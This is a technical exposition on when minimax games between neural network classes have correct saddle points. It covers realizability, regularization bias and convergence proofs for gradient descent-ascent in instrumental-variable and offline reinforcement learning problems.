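Neither {0, 2} nor the interval from 0 to ½ contains the target, but the game lacks a saddle point only with {0, 2}. The interval is convex and compact, so a saddle point exists by Sion's theorem. Adding the target to {0, 2} also gives the game a saddle point, although the class {0, 1, 2} is still not convex.

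With G = {−1, 1}, the game has no saddle point, but a primal player who minimises the worst case still finds f = 1. With G = {0}, the classes contain the true saddle point, but every other f in F also forms a saddle point with g = 0. Saddle-point realizability therefore guarantees that a saddle point exists, but not that every saddle point is correct.

The class {−1, 0, 1} satisfies closedness, which removes the false saddle points. Against f = 0, for example, the dual player can now switch from 0 to 1 and gain ½. More generally, under closedness the maximum over G equals the maximum over all functions. The primal player therefore minimises the original loss over F, and finds f* if F contains it and no other member of F has the same loss.

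Closedness is a stronger condition than the toy game needs. Suppose G is the interval from −0.01 to 0.01. The best reply to f = 0 is 1, which is outside this interval, but the dual player can still gain 0.01 − 0.00005 by choosing 0.01. The dual player has nothing to gain only when f = 1. Similarly, in the demand-curve problem, it is enough that G contains the zero function and, for every wrong f, all small multiples of some function u that correlates positively with the average error of f. If the dual player chooses t·u for a small enough positive t, the gain t·E[u·error] exceeds the penalty t²·E[u²]/2.

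### Interchangeable saddle points

A curved objective can remove false saddle points without a larger dual class. The argument starts from a fact about any game with two saddle points, (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂). They satisfy

L(f₁, g₂) ≤ L(f₁, g₁) ≤ L(f₂, g₁) ≤ L(f₂, g₂) ≤ L(f₁, g₂).

Each step compares a saddle point with the result of one player leaving it, which cannot benefit that player. The chain ends where it began, so all its terms are equal. For every f and g it follows that

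L(f₁, g) ≤ L(f₁, g₁) = L(f₁, g₂) = L(f₂, g₂) ≤ L(f, g₂),

which means that (f₁, g₂) is a saddle point too. The saddle points are therefore interchangeable: the f of any one of them forms a saddle point with the g of any other.

*Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* (2025) states that if the minimax and maximin values are equal, the saddle points are exactly the pairs that combine a minimax choice of f with a maximin choice of g. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that such pairs are saddle points and notes that the proof requires neither convexity nor compactness.

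Suppose F and G contain the true saddle point (f*, g*), and let (f′, g′) be any other saddle point of the restricted game. Since (f*, g*) is also a saddle point of the restricted game, (f′, g*) is one too, by interchangeability. Both f′ and f* are then best choices against g*, so L(f′, g*) = L(f*, g*).

Suppose that L(f, g*) is strictly convex in f, so its value at the midpoint of two different functions is below the average of its values at those functions. If f′ differed from f*, their midpoint would give a lower value of L(f, g*) than f* does, which is impossible because f* minimizes L(f, g*) over all functions. Hence f′ = f*, and every saddle point of the restricted game has the correct primal component.

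The midpoint only has to belong to the unrestricted set, so F need not be convex and the argument covers ordinary network classes. Many settings of the weights may still reach the saddle point, but they all compute f*. The argument fails in the toy game because L(f, 0), which is 0 for every f, is convex in f but not strictly convex.

Uniqueness also matters when one solves the dual player's problem first. In the toy game this gives g = 0, which leaves f undetermined. *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* proves that solving for g first still yields the minimax f if only one f is best against the maximin g. The paper applies this result to finding a measurement that distinguishes two sets of quantum states. It first finds the hardest pair of states to distinguish, then the best measurement for that pair. If a certain matrix has full rank, this best measurement is unique and therefore also optimal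 for the two sets as a whole.

### What a penalty costs

The usual way to make an objective strictly convex is to add a penalty on f, which is called regularization. With a penalty of strength λ > 0, the toy game becomes

L(f, g) = g(1 − f) − g²/2 + λf²/2.

At a saddle point, the slope in f gives g = λf and the slope in g gives g = 1 − f. The solution is

f = 1/(1 + λ), g = λ/(1 + λ).

The saddle point is now unique, but it no longer solves the original problem. Its primal component is about 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and about 0.99 for λ = 0.01, instead of 1.

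The penalty also changes which dual choice the class must contain. If the dual player still has only g = 0, the primal player minimises λf²/2 alone and chooses f = 0, however small λ is. If the dual player has only g = λ/(1 + λ), the primal player's best choice is f = g/λ, which is exactly 1/(1 + λ). A dual class containing only this g is therefore enough, and closedness is unnecessary.

However, such a small dual class has to be accurate, because the primal player chooses g/λ and any error in g is therefore divided by λ. At λ = 0.01, an error of 0.005 in g shifts f by 0.5. A richer dual class reduces this sensitivity because the dual player can then react to a wrong f.

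The penalty in Zhu and colleagues' problem likewise makes the correct g nonzero. Their realizability assumption therefore requires the dual networks to represent exactly the average error that the penalised solution still makes at each z.

Zhan and colleagues show how a penalty affects the amount of data needed in offline reinforcement learning, which learns a decision rule from recorded data. In their setup, the primal player maximises. Without a penalty, their method can choose a bad action even with infinite data and a realizable saddle point. With a penalty of fixed strength α, the amount of data needed to come within ε of the penalised optimum grows like 1/ε⁴. To come within ε of the true optimum, they shrink α in proportion to ε, and the amount of data needed grows like 1/ε⁶. Halving ε then takes 64 times as much data, compared with 16 times when α is fixed. The classes must also contain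 the saddle point for the α in use, so a stricter accuracy goal requires a new realizability assumption.

A small penalty does not always bias the solution. Minimising −x over the interval from 0 to 1 gives x = 1. Adding the penalty λx²/2 with 0 < λ ≤ 1 leaves the minimiser at 1, because the unconstrained minimiser, 1/λ, is at least 1. Zhan and colleagues' problem is also linear before they add the penalty, and they prove a similar result. When α is below a threshold that depends on the decision problem, the primal half of the solution is exactly one of the optimal solutions of the original problem, and the dual half moves by at most a constant times α.

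A different objective can avoid the bias altogether. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Instrumental Variable Regression and L₂ Convergence Guarantees without Identification or Closedness*, treat the demand-curve equation as a constraint and use

L(f,g) = ½E[f(X)²] + E[g(Z)·(Y − f(X))].

This objective has no −g²/2 term, so an unrestricted dual player can make it arbitrarily large whenever the equation is violated. The primal player therefore has to satisfy the equation exactly, and the penalty only selects among its solutions. The scalar version, f²/2 + g(1 − f), has its saddle point at f = 1, g = 1.

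The selection matters when the equation has several solutions. Suppose the price takes two values equally often, Y is always 1 and Z carries no information. The equation requires only that the two values of f average 1, so 1 + t and 1 − t solve it for any t. Their mean square is 1 + t², so the penalty selects t = 0.

Bennett and colleagues then prove that if F contains the selected solution f* and G contains some correct g, then f* is the only solution to the minimax problem over F and G. The proof combines the strict convexity argument above with the fact that a saddle point remains one when the problem is restricted to classes that contain it. It does not assume closedness.

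The difficulty is now in the dual half, which requires a function g with E[g(Z) | X] = f*(X), and such a g may not exist. Suppose that averaging over Z shrinks the i-th independent component of g by a factor of i, so that each component of g must be i times that of f*. If the components of f* are 1/i², those of g are 1/i, and their squares have a finite sum. If the components of f* are 1/i, every component of g must be 1, so the sum of squares is infinite and no square-integrable g exists.

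Bennett and colleagues show that their game has a saddle point exactly when a suitable g with finite mean square exists. The minimax and maximin values are equal whether or not such a g exists. When it doesn't, saddle-point realizability fails for every dual class, no matter how large the networks are.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, avoid the penalty by requiring the dual class to contain functions that describe the future rewards of every candidate decision rule, not only the best one. This requirement, together with the condition that some rule satisfies the constraints by a positive margin, rules out false saddle points, and the amount of data needed grows only as 1/ε².

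### Classes that only come close

Exact realizability is hard to justify for networks of a fixed size. Zhu and colleagues support their assumption with universal approximation theorems, under which large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But networks can approximate a function arbitrarily well without representing it exactly. For example, the network σ(ax) approaches a step function as a grows but never equals it.

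Some proofs assume instead that a member of the class minimizes the objective for a given multiplier. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) shows that this is also a realizability assumption. If a class can approximate every target, the infimum of its loss is the average over inputs of the lowest loss possible at each one. A member attains this infimum only if its prediction is optimal at almost every input.

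Gupta and Yang (2018) prove a theorem for classes that only come close, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*. In their game, an attacker corrupts the sensor readings of a control system and an observer tries to recover the true ones. The theorem assumes that the unrestricted game has a saddle point (f*, g*) and that two conditions hold:

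- For every f there is an f̂ in F such that L(f̂, g) and L(f, g) differ by at most ε for every g.
- For every g there is a ĝ in G such that L(f, ĝ) and L(f, g) differ by at most ε for every f.

F and G therefore contain a 3ε-approximate saddle point of the unrestricted game, meaning that neither player can gain more than 3ε by switching to any other function, even one outside F and G.

To prove it, take the f̂ that approximates f* and the ĝ that approximates g*. For every f,

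L(f̂, ĝ) ≤ L(f*, ĝ) + ε ≤ L(f*, g*) + ε ≤ L(f, g*) + ε ≤ L(f, ĝ) + 2ε.

The primal player can therefore gain at most 2ε, and the symmetric argument gives the same bound for the dual player. Gupta and Yang get 3ε because they allow another ε in the step from L(f*, ĝ) to L(f*, g*), but that step adds no error, since g* is a best reply to f*. The proof uses the two conditions only for f* and g*, so the classes do not have to approximate every other function.

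If the classes approximate only f* and g*, the factor of 2 cannot be improved. Consider a game with these payoffs:

| | g* | ĝ |
|---|---|---|
| f* | 0 | 0 |
| f̂ | 0 | ε |
| f′ | 0 | −ε |

The pair (f*, g*) is a saddle point, and replacing f* with f̂ or g* with ĝ changes any payoff by at most ε. If F contains only f̂ and G contains only ĝ, the primal player could gain exactly 2ε by switching to f′.

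The theorem's demanding condition is that one approximation must work against every opponent. In the toy game with unrestricted players, L(f, g) and L(f̂, g) differ by |g|·|f − f̂|, which has no upper limit as g grows, so the condition fails unless f̂ equals f. The theorem's conclusion can also fail. If G contains only ĝ = 0.01 instead of 0, an unrestricted primal player can drive the objective to minus infinity by raising f.

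Bounding f and g fixes this. Suppose f lies between 0 and 2 and g between −1 and 1, with f̂ = 0.99 and ĝ = 0.01. Both conditions then hold for the saddle point with ε just above 0.01, so neither player can gain more than about 0.02. The largest actual gain is about 0.01, when the primal player moves to f = 2.

For the demand-curve objective, replacing f by f̂ changes the payoff by at most the root-mean-square size of g times the root-mean-square distance between f and f̂. Approximating f* well on average is therefore enough if the size of g is bounded. In a Wasserstein GAN, the corresponding bound is the limit on the discriminator's slope. If two generators turn the same noise into samples that are ε apart on average, their payoffs differ by at most ε for every allowed discriminator. Gupta and Yang assume the two conditions and do not derive them for particular networks.

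The theorem shows that the classes contain a good pair, but training may end at another pair where the players' possible gains are equally small. In the bounded toy game, neither player can gain more than 0.02 at f = 0.8, g = 0, although f is 0.2 away from the target.

Curvature limits this distance. Suppose that L(f, g*) curves upward in f at least as strongly as λf²/2, that F and G contain (f*, g*), and that neither player can gain more than δ at the pair (f′, g′). Then

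L(f′, g*) ≤ L(f′, g′) + δ ≤ L(f*, g′) + 2δ ≤ L(f*, g*) + 2δ,

and the curvature implies that f′ is at most 2√(δ/λ) away from f*.

Bennett et al. and Zhan et al. prove similar bounds for finite data and classes that do not contain the saddle point. Both bounds include a term proportional to the square root of the misspecification, so bringing the class a hundred times closer to the saddle point makes that term ten times smaller.

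The penalty's bias makes the total error more sensitive to ε, the combined misspecification and optimisation error. In Zhan and colleagues' analysis, a penalty of strength α adds a bias of order α, while ε contributes a term of order √(ε/α). Setting α near the cube root of ε minimises the total error, which is then of the same order as α. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the error relative to the true optimum is about 0.1. With a fixed penalty, the error relative to the penalised problem's optimum is about 0.03.

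## Convergence of infinitely wide networks under a realizability assumption

Realizability can guarantee that a restricted class contains a good pair of functions, but not that training will find it. Zhu and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent finds it when both networks are infinitely wide and their class contains the saddle point. Their proof needs realizability at one identifiable step, so we can ask what the assumption contributes there and what could replace it.

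### The game and the updates

As in the demand-curve and policy-evaluation problems, the task is to find a function f whose error Φ averages to zero at every value of Z. The error may be any expression that is linear in f apart from a constant. The penalised objective is

L(f,g) = E[ g(Z)·Φ − g(Z)²/2 + λΨ ],

where Ψ is a convex penalty on f, usually f(X)², and λ is its strength. Each player uses a two-layer network with N neurons:

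f(x) = (α/N) · sum over the neurons of b(β)·σ(w·x + c).

Each neuron has its own parameters w, c and β. The activation σ can be the sigmoid, and b is a bounded odd function such as tanh, which keeps the output weight b(β) between −1 and 1. The scale α multiplies the whole network. All parameters start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so positive and negative values of β are equally likely. In an infinitely wide network, the neurons' contributions therefore cancel, and both players start at the zero function.

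At each step, training draws one observation (x, y, z) and updates both networks at once. For the demand curve, with θ for the primal weights and ω for the dual weights, the updates are

θ_new = θ + η·[g(z) − 2λf(x)]·(slope of f(x) in θ),

ω_new = ω + η·[y − f(x) − g(z)]·(slope of g(z) in ω).

The dual update is ordinary regression of the current error y − f(x) on z. The primal update raises f(x) where the dual network predicts that f is too low, while the penalty shrinks f(x) towards zero.

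### From neurons to a distribution

A neuron's update depends on the other neurons only through f and g, the functions the two networks compute. Two neurons with the same parameters therefore move together, so training can be described by the share of neurons at each parameter setting. As N grows and the steps shrink, these shares become a probability distribution, μ for the primal network and ν for the dual one, and the randomness of individual observations averages out.

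Training then resembles the flow of a fluid. Each neuron moves at a velocity that depends on its own parameters and on the current f and g. The distribution changes only through this movement, and no neuron appears, disappears or jumps. When every velocity points in the direction that lowers an objective fastest, the motion is called a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance here is like the one used for GANs, except that it compares distributions of neurons instead of samples and uses the root-mean-square distance instead of the average. In a game, the primal neurons move to decrease L and the dual neurons move to increase it, so L can rise or fall.

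This description is useful because f is linear in μ. If two populations pool their neurons in equal shares, the pooled network computes the average of their two functions. L is therefore convex in μ and concave in ν under pooling, although it is neither convex nor concave in the weights.

However, training moves neurons instead of pooling them, which can give a different result. Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(β). Pooling equal populations at β = 0 and β = 4 gives an average output of 0.50, while moving every neuron to the midpoint, β = 2, gives 0.96. The convexity that holds under pooling does not carry over to movement, and the proof must account for the difference.

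Zhu and colleagues also bound the error of using this limit in place of a real network. For a fixed training time T, the error vanishes as the width grows and the step size shrinks, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially in T.

### Where the proof needs realizability

Their Assumption 4.2 is that the saddle point (f*, g*) of the penalised game between unrestricted players has both f* and g* equal to infinitely wide networks of the form above with α = 1. The pair is then still a saddle point when both players are restricted to such networks.

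The proof first shows, without using this assumption, that any stationary pair of populations computes (f*, g*). A pair is stationary if the velocity is zero at every possible parameter setting, including settings that no neuron currently has. Let h(x) be the rate at which L changes when f changes at x. A neuron's velocity comes from the gradient, with respect to its parameters, of the average product of h and the neuron's output. For a stationary pair, this gradient is zero everywhere, so the average product is the same for every neuron. It is zero for the neuron whose parameters are all zero, because that neuron outputs zero, so it is zero for every neuron. By universal approximation, sums of neurons can come as close as desired to h itself, so the average of h² is zero, and therefore h is zero. The same argument works for g. Since L is convex-concave in the functions, a pair at which both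 rates of change are zero everywhere is a saddle point.

This reasoning shows that any stationary pair is correct, but not that one exists. If the networks cannot compute f* and g* exactly, it implies that none exists.

Realizability supplies one. By assumption, some population μ† computes f* at α = 1. Take the starting population μ₀ and replace a fraction 1/α of its neurons with neurons drawn from μ†:

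μ* = (1/α)·μ† + (1 − 1/α)·μ₀.

The starting neurons' outputs cancel, and the scale α compensates for the small share of new neurons, so μ* computes exactly f*. The same construction gives the dual population ν*. Each lies within Wasserstein distance D/α of its starting population, where the constant D depends on how much μ† and its dual counterpart differ from the normal distribution.

The rest of the proof tracks the Wasserstein distance W between the current populations and this solution. In the toy game g(1 − f) − g²/2, the interaction between the players cancelled and the term −g²/2 pulled the pair inwards. A penalty λf² adds a similar pull on f. If e and h are the distances of f and g from their saddle-point values, (e² + h²)/2 then changes at the rate

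−2λe² − h².

For the networks, Zhu and colleagues obtain

rate of change of W²/2 ≤ −η·V + η·C/α, where V = E[ λΨ(f − f*) + (g − g*)² ].

The term C/α is the error from moving neurons instead of pooling them. The neurons only need to move a distance of order 1/α, and the error from their curvature grows with the square of that distance. Multiplying this error by the scale α gives a term of order 1/α.

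### Two rates, both for the best moment

As long as V exceeds C/α, the populations keep approaching the solution. W² starts at no more than about D²/α² and cannot become negative, so V cannot stay large for long. With η = 1/α², averaging the inequality over time gives a bound of order 1/T + 1/α on the smallest value of V up to time T.

The guarantee therefore applies to the best moment of training, not to the last one. After V has dropped to C/α, the networks could drift away again without contradicting the proof. A user cannot identify the best moment by monitoring V, because V depends on the unknown f* and g*.

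The toy game converges exponentially, while this bound shrinks only like 1/T. In the toy game, the quantity that decreases and the quantity that determines how fast it decreases are both distances in f and g. In the networks, W measures distance between populations of neurons. Very different populations can compute nearly the same function, so W can be large even when V is small.

A second theorem concerns the penalised loss J(f), the value of L after the dual player's best reply. If the penalty is at least as curved as some multiple of f², the smallest excess loss J(f) − J(f*) up to time T is of order T^(−1/2) + α^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, T and α would each have to be about 40,000 to reach an excess loss of 0.01.

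For the demand curve this second rate is needlessly slow. Zhu and colleagues multiply the distance between f and f* by a bound on the slope of J, but f* minimises J over all functions, so the slope there is zero. Expanding the square gives

J(f) − J(f*) = ½E[(E[f − f* | Z])²] + λE[(f − f*)²] ≤ (½ + λ)·E[(f − f*)²].

The first theorem bounds the right-hand side by a multiple of 1/T + 1/α. For a fixed λ, the excess loss therefore shrinks at the same rate, and the 40,000 drops to a few hundred, again ignoring constants.

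### The target is the penalised solution

Both theorems measure the distance to f*, which differs from the true function whenever the penalty matters. One of the paper's own applications shows how large the difference can be. In its asset-pricing model, the unknown f describes how investors' valuation of extra consumption varies with consumption growth c. It satisfies

E[ r·f(c′) − f(c) | c ] = 0,

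where c′ is next period's growth and r is an adjusted return. The true f is positive, but f = 0 also satisfies the equation. With the penalty f(c′)², the objective J is zero at f = 0 and positive for every other function, so the penalised saddle point is the pair of zero functions. Assumption 4.2 holds trivially. The infinitely wide networks start at this saddle point and never leave it. The convergence theorem is correct in this case, but it gives no information about investors. A normalisation, such as fixing the value of f at one growth rate, would be needed to exclude the zero solution.

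The distortion is less drastic in the demand-curve problem. If averaging over X given Z shrinks some component of f by a factor s, the penalised solution keeps a fraction s²/(s² + 2λ) of that component. At λ = 0.01 it keeps 98% of a component with s = 1 but only a third of one with s = 0.1, so it mostly loses the features of the demand curve that Z carries little information about.

The penalty can also make the assumption easier to satisfy. At the saddle point, f*(x) equals E[g*(Z) | X = x]/(2λ), which is an average over Z and so tends to be smooth. If the true demand curve has a jump, it lies outside the network class, because the neurons' weights have a finite mean square, which limits the slope of f. The class may still contain the penalised solution.

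### Existence or membership

Zhu and colleagues introduce Assumption 4.2 to ensure that a saddle point exists. At infinite width, one almost certainly exists, because pooling neurons makes the function class convex.

Compactness is the only condition of Sion's theorem that the class fails, and adding the limits of the class restores it. Sigmoid neurons have bounded outputs and approach step functions as their inner weights grow. If the inputs have a density, the neurons and their limits form a compact set of functions in mean-square distance. The closure of the set of their averages is then also compact. By Sion's theorem, the game on this enlarged class has a saddle point, whatever the true function is. Since networks come arbitrarily close to every function in the enlarged class, the original class contains an ε-approximate saddle point for every ε > 0.

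The assumption matters mainly because it ensures that the saddle point of the network game is also that of the unrestricted game. A small example shows that this is separate from whether a saddle point exists. Let the primal network have no input, so that f = ½ · (average of tanh(β)), and let it play the unpenalised toy game g(1 − f) − g²/2 against an unrestricted dual player. The network can reach any value strictly between −½ and ½. The enlarged class includes ½ and has the saddle point (½, ½) found earlier. The network approaches this point only if its neurons drift towards infinite β, so no stationary pair exists. Adding the missing endpoint would give the game a saddle point, but with f = ½ instead of the correct value, 1.

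### What universal approximation provides

Zhu and colleagues call the assumption "quite general", citing universal approximation theorems. Those theorems allow sums of neurons with coefficients of any size. This is enough to prove that stationary pairs are correct, because that part of the proof uses the sums only to test whether h is zero. Constructing μ*, however, requires f* itself to be a network with output weights below a fixed bound.

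The bound excludes many simple-looking functions. With one input, a sigmoid neuron only rises or only falls, by less than 1 in total, and its output weight is below 1 in absolute value. The rises and falls of a network with α = 1 therefore add up to less than 1. A sine wave that completes five full cycles between −0.5 and 0.5 has rises and falls totalling 10. Every network in the class has an error of at least 0.44 somewhere on this wave, which is hardly better than the zero function's maximum error of 0.5.

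A larger α relaxes this limit. If f* needs a total weight of α₀ instead of 1, the construction can replace a fraction α₀/α of the starting neurons, and the proof still holds with larger constants. However, no finite α helps if the function requires infinitely steep neurons.

The proof also requires the chi-square divergence between μ† and the normal starting distribution μ₀ to be finite, because it uses this divergence to bound the constant D. The divergence is the average over μ₀ of (μ†/μ₀ − 1)². If μ† is a normal distribution shifted by a distance m, this gives D = √(exp(m²) − 1), which is 1.3 for m = 1, 90 for m = 3 and about 270,000 for m = 5. If μ† is a normal distribution with variance 2 or more, or consists of finitely many neurons, the divergence is infinite. So even when f* is an ordinary finite network, the proof needs another, more spread-out population of neurons that computes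 the same function.

A finite divergence also means that f* is a reweighted average of the starting neurons, with weights that have a finite mean square. A model that kept its random starting neurons fixed and learned only how much to weight each one could also represent f*. As written, the proof therefore covers only targets that do not require the network to learn new features.

Exact membership is probably not essential. Suppose that some pair of populations computes f* and g* to within δ. The velocities at that pair are then of order αδ instead of zero, and the distance to travel is of order D/α, so the same proof would give an additional error of order Dδ. Universal approximation theorems allow δ to be as small as desired, but they do not limit how fast D may grow as δ shrinks.

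### Networks with fixed features

Earlier proofs for the same kind of game relied on a different simplification. If a network is very wide and its weights stay close to their starting values W₀, then

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + (slope of f(x; W₀) in the weights)·(W − W₀).

The right-hand side is linear in W, with the starting slopes as fixed features of x. Under this neural tangent kernel approximation, the objective is convex-concave in the weights themselves, so standard results for convex-concave games apply.

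Liao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Neural Estimation of Structural Equation Model*, analyse the penalised game using ReLU networks with m neurons per layer. They keep the weights within a fixed distance of their starting values and update both players with one new observation at each step. The final estimate is the average of the functions from all T steps. With two layers, its excess loss over the best network in the class is of order T^(−1/2) + m^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For deeper networks, the second term becomes m^(−1/6). Halving this width term requires 16 times the width for two-layer networks and 64 times for deeper ones.

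The theorem of Liao and colleagues requires closedness of the dual class. It does not require f* to lie in the primal class, since it compares the result with the best available network. They need closedness because they judge an estimate by its loss after the dual player's best reply. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance to a single saddle point, so they need only one correct dual function. Closedness is demanding for a finite random network, but Liao and colleagues note that an approximation error in the bound can replace it.

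They also bound the distance to the true function, which the mean-field theorems do not. This bound further assumes that the network class contains the penalised solution, and it requires the true function to be smooth, meaning that little of it lies in components that Z barely reveals. For a smoothness index of 1, the squared error is of order T^(−1/4) + m^(−1/8) with the best choice of penalty.

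Zhu and colleagues present learned features as the main advantage of their approach, since their neurons can move by an amount of order 1/α. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the neurons move usefully. At α = 1, where neurons can move a long way, the error term C/α in the accuracy guarantee is of the same order as the functions themselves. Making this term small requires a large α, but then the neurons barely move and the network is again nearly linear in its weights. The paper acknowledges this trade-off. Its theorem connects the two regimes, but it is informative mainly when the features are nearly fixed.

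### A solution that exists by construction

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (Chen, Nitanda and colleagues, 2025) solves the demand-curve problem with two networks that both minimise, so neither is an opponent. The first network learns to predict f(X) from Z. The second computes f and then adjusts so that this prediction matches Y. However, every change in f alters what the first network has to predict, so the problem for f is not convex even in the distribution of its neurons.

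They add random noise to each gradient step, which again acts as an entropy term, a bonus for spreading the neurons out. With this term and a penalty on large weights, they prove that both networks have an optimal distribution of neurons, given bounded data and smooth, bounded neurons. They need no realizability assumption because they define the solution as the best distribution instead of requiring an outside function to belong to the class. This solution differs from the original one by an amount that depends on the noise. As the noise goes to zero, any limit of the solutions solves the problem without the entropy term.

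Their convergence theorem requires a minimum amount of noise, though. They enforce the first network's task through a multiplier κ, and a larger κ keeps the method closer to the original problem. The product of the two networks' noise levels must be at least 4R³κ/c, where R bounds the neurons' outputs and slopes and c is a tolerance that contributes to the error. With R = 1 and c = 0.1, the product must be at least 40 for κ = 1 and 400 for κ = 10. With the noise split evenly between the networks, a weight penalty of 1 and one parameter per neuron, raising κ from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound on the number of steps by more than 10⁵⁰. In tests on offline policy evaluation, the method nevertheless matched and sometimes beat the leading two-stage method with neural networks.

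In games between two populations, an entropy term guarantees a saddle point but not convergence. In 2025, *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* still listed the convergence of simultaneous noisy descent-ascent as an open problem. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed that it can fail by finding endless cycles. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) studies convergence from nearby starting points, in minimisation problems and in a class of games.

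The cycling example has a payoff that is linear in each player's population. The demand-curve objective has curvature from the terms −g²/2 and λf², so the example does not show that Zhu and colleagues' training can cycle. But their theorem does not rule out cycling at α = 1, where the error term is too large for the bound to control the path.

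## Convergence of networks of finite width

With a finite training set, we can derive the existence of a saddle point instead of assuming it. A wide enough network can produce any outputs at the n training inputs, so the architecture does not restrict the player's choice of outputs on the sample. In a two-layer network, n hidden neurons are typically enough, because the values of n random neurons with a common activation function at these inputs form n linearly independent vectors, which the output weights can combine into any vector of outputs.

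Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove convergence for two such networks when the objective has the separable form

L(f,g) = I₁(f) + I₂(f,g) − I₃(g).

Here I₁ and I₃ are smooth and strongly convex in the outputs at the training points, and the coupling I₂ is bilinear in the two players' outputs. The penalised demand-curve objective has this form, with I₁ = λf², I₂ = −gf and I₃ = g²/2 − gy at each data point.

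They still assume that a saddle point exists, and defend this by noting that realizable GANs have one and that training keeps the weights in a bounded region. The circle game showed that bounded choices do not guarantee a saddle point, but the assumption is unnecessary for this objective. Because the objective is strongly curved in both players' outputs, there is exactly one saddle point among all lists of outputs, and wide networks can produce both players' parts of it.

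### What the sample leaves open

The saddle point of the sample game can solve the original problem poorly. If every observation in the demand-curve problem has its own value of Z, an unrestricted dual player sets g(zᵢ) = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) at each point, and the objective becomes the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/2 plus the penalty. This is plain regression, which the game was designed to avoid. If the prices are also all different, the solution is f(xᵢ) = yᵢ/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 0.01, the network reproduces 98% of every observed quantity, including the noise.

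The objective also does not constrain f between the training points. Two networks that agree on the whole sample are equally good solutions of the sample game, however much they differ at a new price. The convergence theorem does not describe which solution training reaches from a given starting point. To estimate the average error at a given z, g has to pool observations with similar values of Z, which requires some limit on the dual class or on its training.

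### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Even if the right outputs are within reach, gradient training could stop at weights that do not produce them. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition rules this out for a single player. A function h satisfies it with modulus μ > 0 if, for every θ,

h(θ) − min h ≤ ‖∇h(θ)‖²/(2μ),

where ∇h is the vector of slopes. The slope can vanish only where h is at its minimum. If θ follows the slope downhill in continuous time, h falls at the rate ‖∇h‖², so the excess h − min h shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt). Strongly convex functions satisfy the condition, but so do some functions that are not convex.

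The earlier two-weight network f = ab, with loss (1 − ab)²/2, shows how the modulus depends on the weights. The partial derivatives of the loss are −(1 − ab)b and −(1 − ab)a, and their squares add up to 2(a² + b²) times the loss. The inequality therefore holds at (a, b) with modulus a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) but only 0.0002 at (0.01, 0.01). At (0, 0) the inequality fails for any positive modulus, since both derivatives are zero but the loss is ½.

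For a network with many outputs, the role of the pair (b,a) is played by the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each training output and a column for each weight. Its entries are the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. If its smallest singular value σ is positive, then to first order, a weight change of length at most 1/σ can move the outputs by one unit in any direction. If σ is zero, there is a direction in which small weight changes cannot move the outputs to first order, and training may stall there. If the loss is strongly convex in the outputs with modulus μ, it satisfies the PŁ condition in the weights with modulus μσ².

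In a game, the two-sided PŁ condition requires this of both players. With θ for the primal weights and ω for the dual weights,

L(θ,ω) − min over θ′ of L(θ′,ω) ≤ ‖∇_θ L‖²/(2μ₁),

max over ω′ of L(θ,ω′) − L(θ,ω) ≤ ‖∇_ω L‖²/(2μ₂).

The left-hand sides are what each player could gain by moving alone. If both slopes are zero, neither player can gain anything, so every stationary point is a saddle point. This rules out the false solutions that can attract training in general games.

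However, the condition does not prevent cycling or divergence. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that gradient descent-ascent can diverge in such games when both players move simultaneously and at similar speeds. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) has a similar negative result as its title.

They therefore alternate steps between the two players, with very different step sizes. The dual player's step size is 1/K and the primal player's is μ₂²/(18K³), where K bounds how fast the gradient of L changes with the weights. If μ₂ is a tenth of K, the dual player's step size is 1,800 times the primal player's.

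### Keeping the Jacobian from collapsing

At a random starting point, σ is positive with high probability, but it can shrink as the weights change. Earlier convergence proofs for hidden convex-concave games often assumed a lower bound on σ throughout training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis derive one by showing that the weights stay close to their starting values.

If the Jacobian changes by at most β for each unit of distance in the weights, then σ stays above half its starting value σ₀ within a radius

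R = σ₀/(2β).

The remaining step is to show that the whole training path is shorter than R. Since L can both rise and fall in a game, the proof tracks a potential P that only falls, taken from a 2020 theorem by Yang, Kiyavash and He. P is the amount by which the primal player's worst case exceeds the value of the game, plus a fixed multiple of what the dual player could gain by changing its reply.

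Under the two-sided PŁ condition, each round of steps multiplies P by at most

c = 1 − μ₁μ₂²/(36K³).

If μ₁ and μ₂ are both K/10, each round removes at least 1/36,000 of the potential, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about 83,000 rounds. In round t, the weights move at most a constant times c^(t/2)·√P₀, where P₀ is the starting potential. These bounds shrink geometrically, so the total distance the weights move is finite and at most proportional to √P₀.

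The bound on the path length requires the PŁ condition, and the PŁ condition requires a short path. This apparent circularity is resolved by considering the first round in which the weights leave the ball of radius R, if they ever do. The condition held until then, so the bound applies to the path so far. If the bound is below R, the weights cannot have left.

The bound becomes small enough when the networks are wide. With m hidden neurons, σ₀ grows roughly like √m, because many neurons can contribute to each change in the outputs. The weights then need to move less to reach the solution, while the radius R grows. The starting variances keep the initial outputs from growing with m. As Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note, a small P₀ means that the starting pair is already "mildly close" to equilibrium. Like the proofs for networks with fixed features, this proof therefore gives little insight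 into networks whose weights change substantially during training.

### Ten million neurons for a thousand examples

The theorem requires each network to have a width of order

μ²n³/d,

up to constants and logarithms, where d is the number of inputs and μ is that player's strong convexity modulus in the outputs. With high probability, alternating descent-ascent then converges to a saddle point exponentially fast. This guarantee covers the final weights, whereas the infinite-width theorem of Zhu and colleagues covers only the best moment of training.

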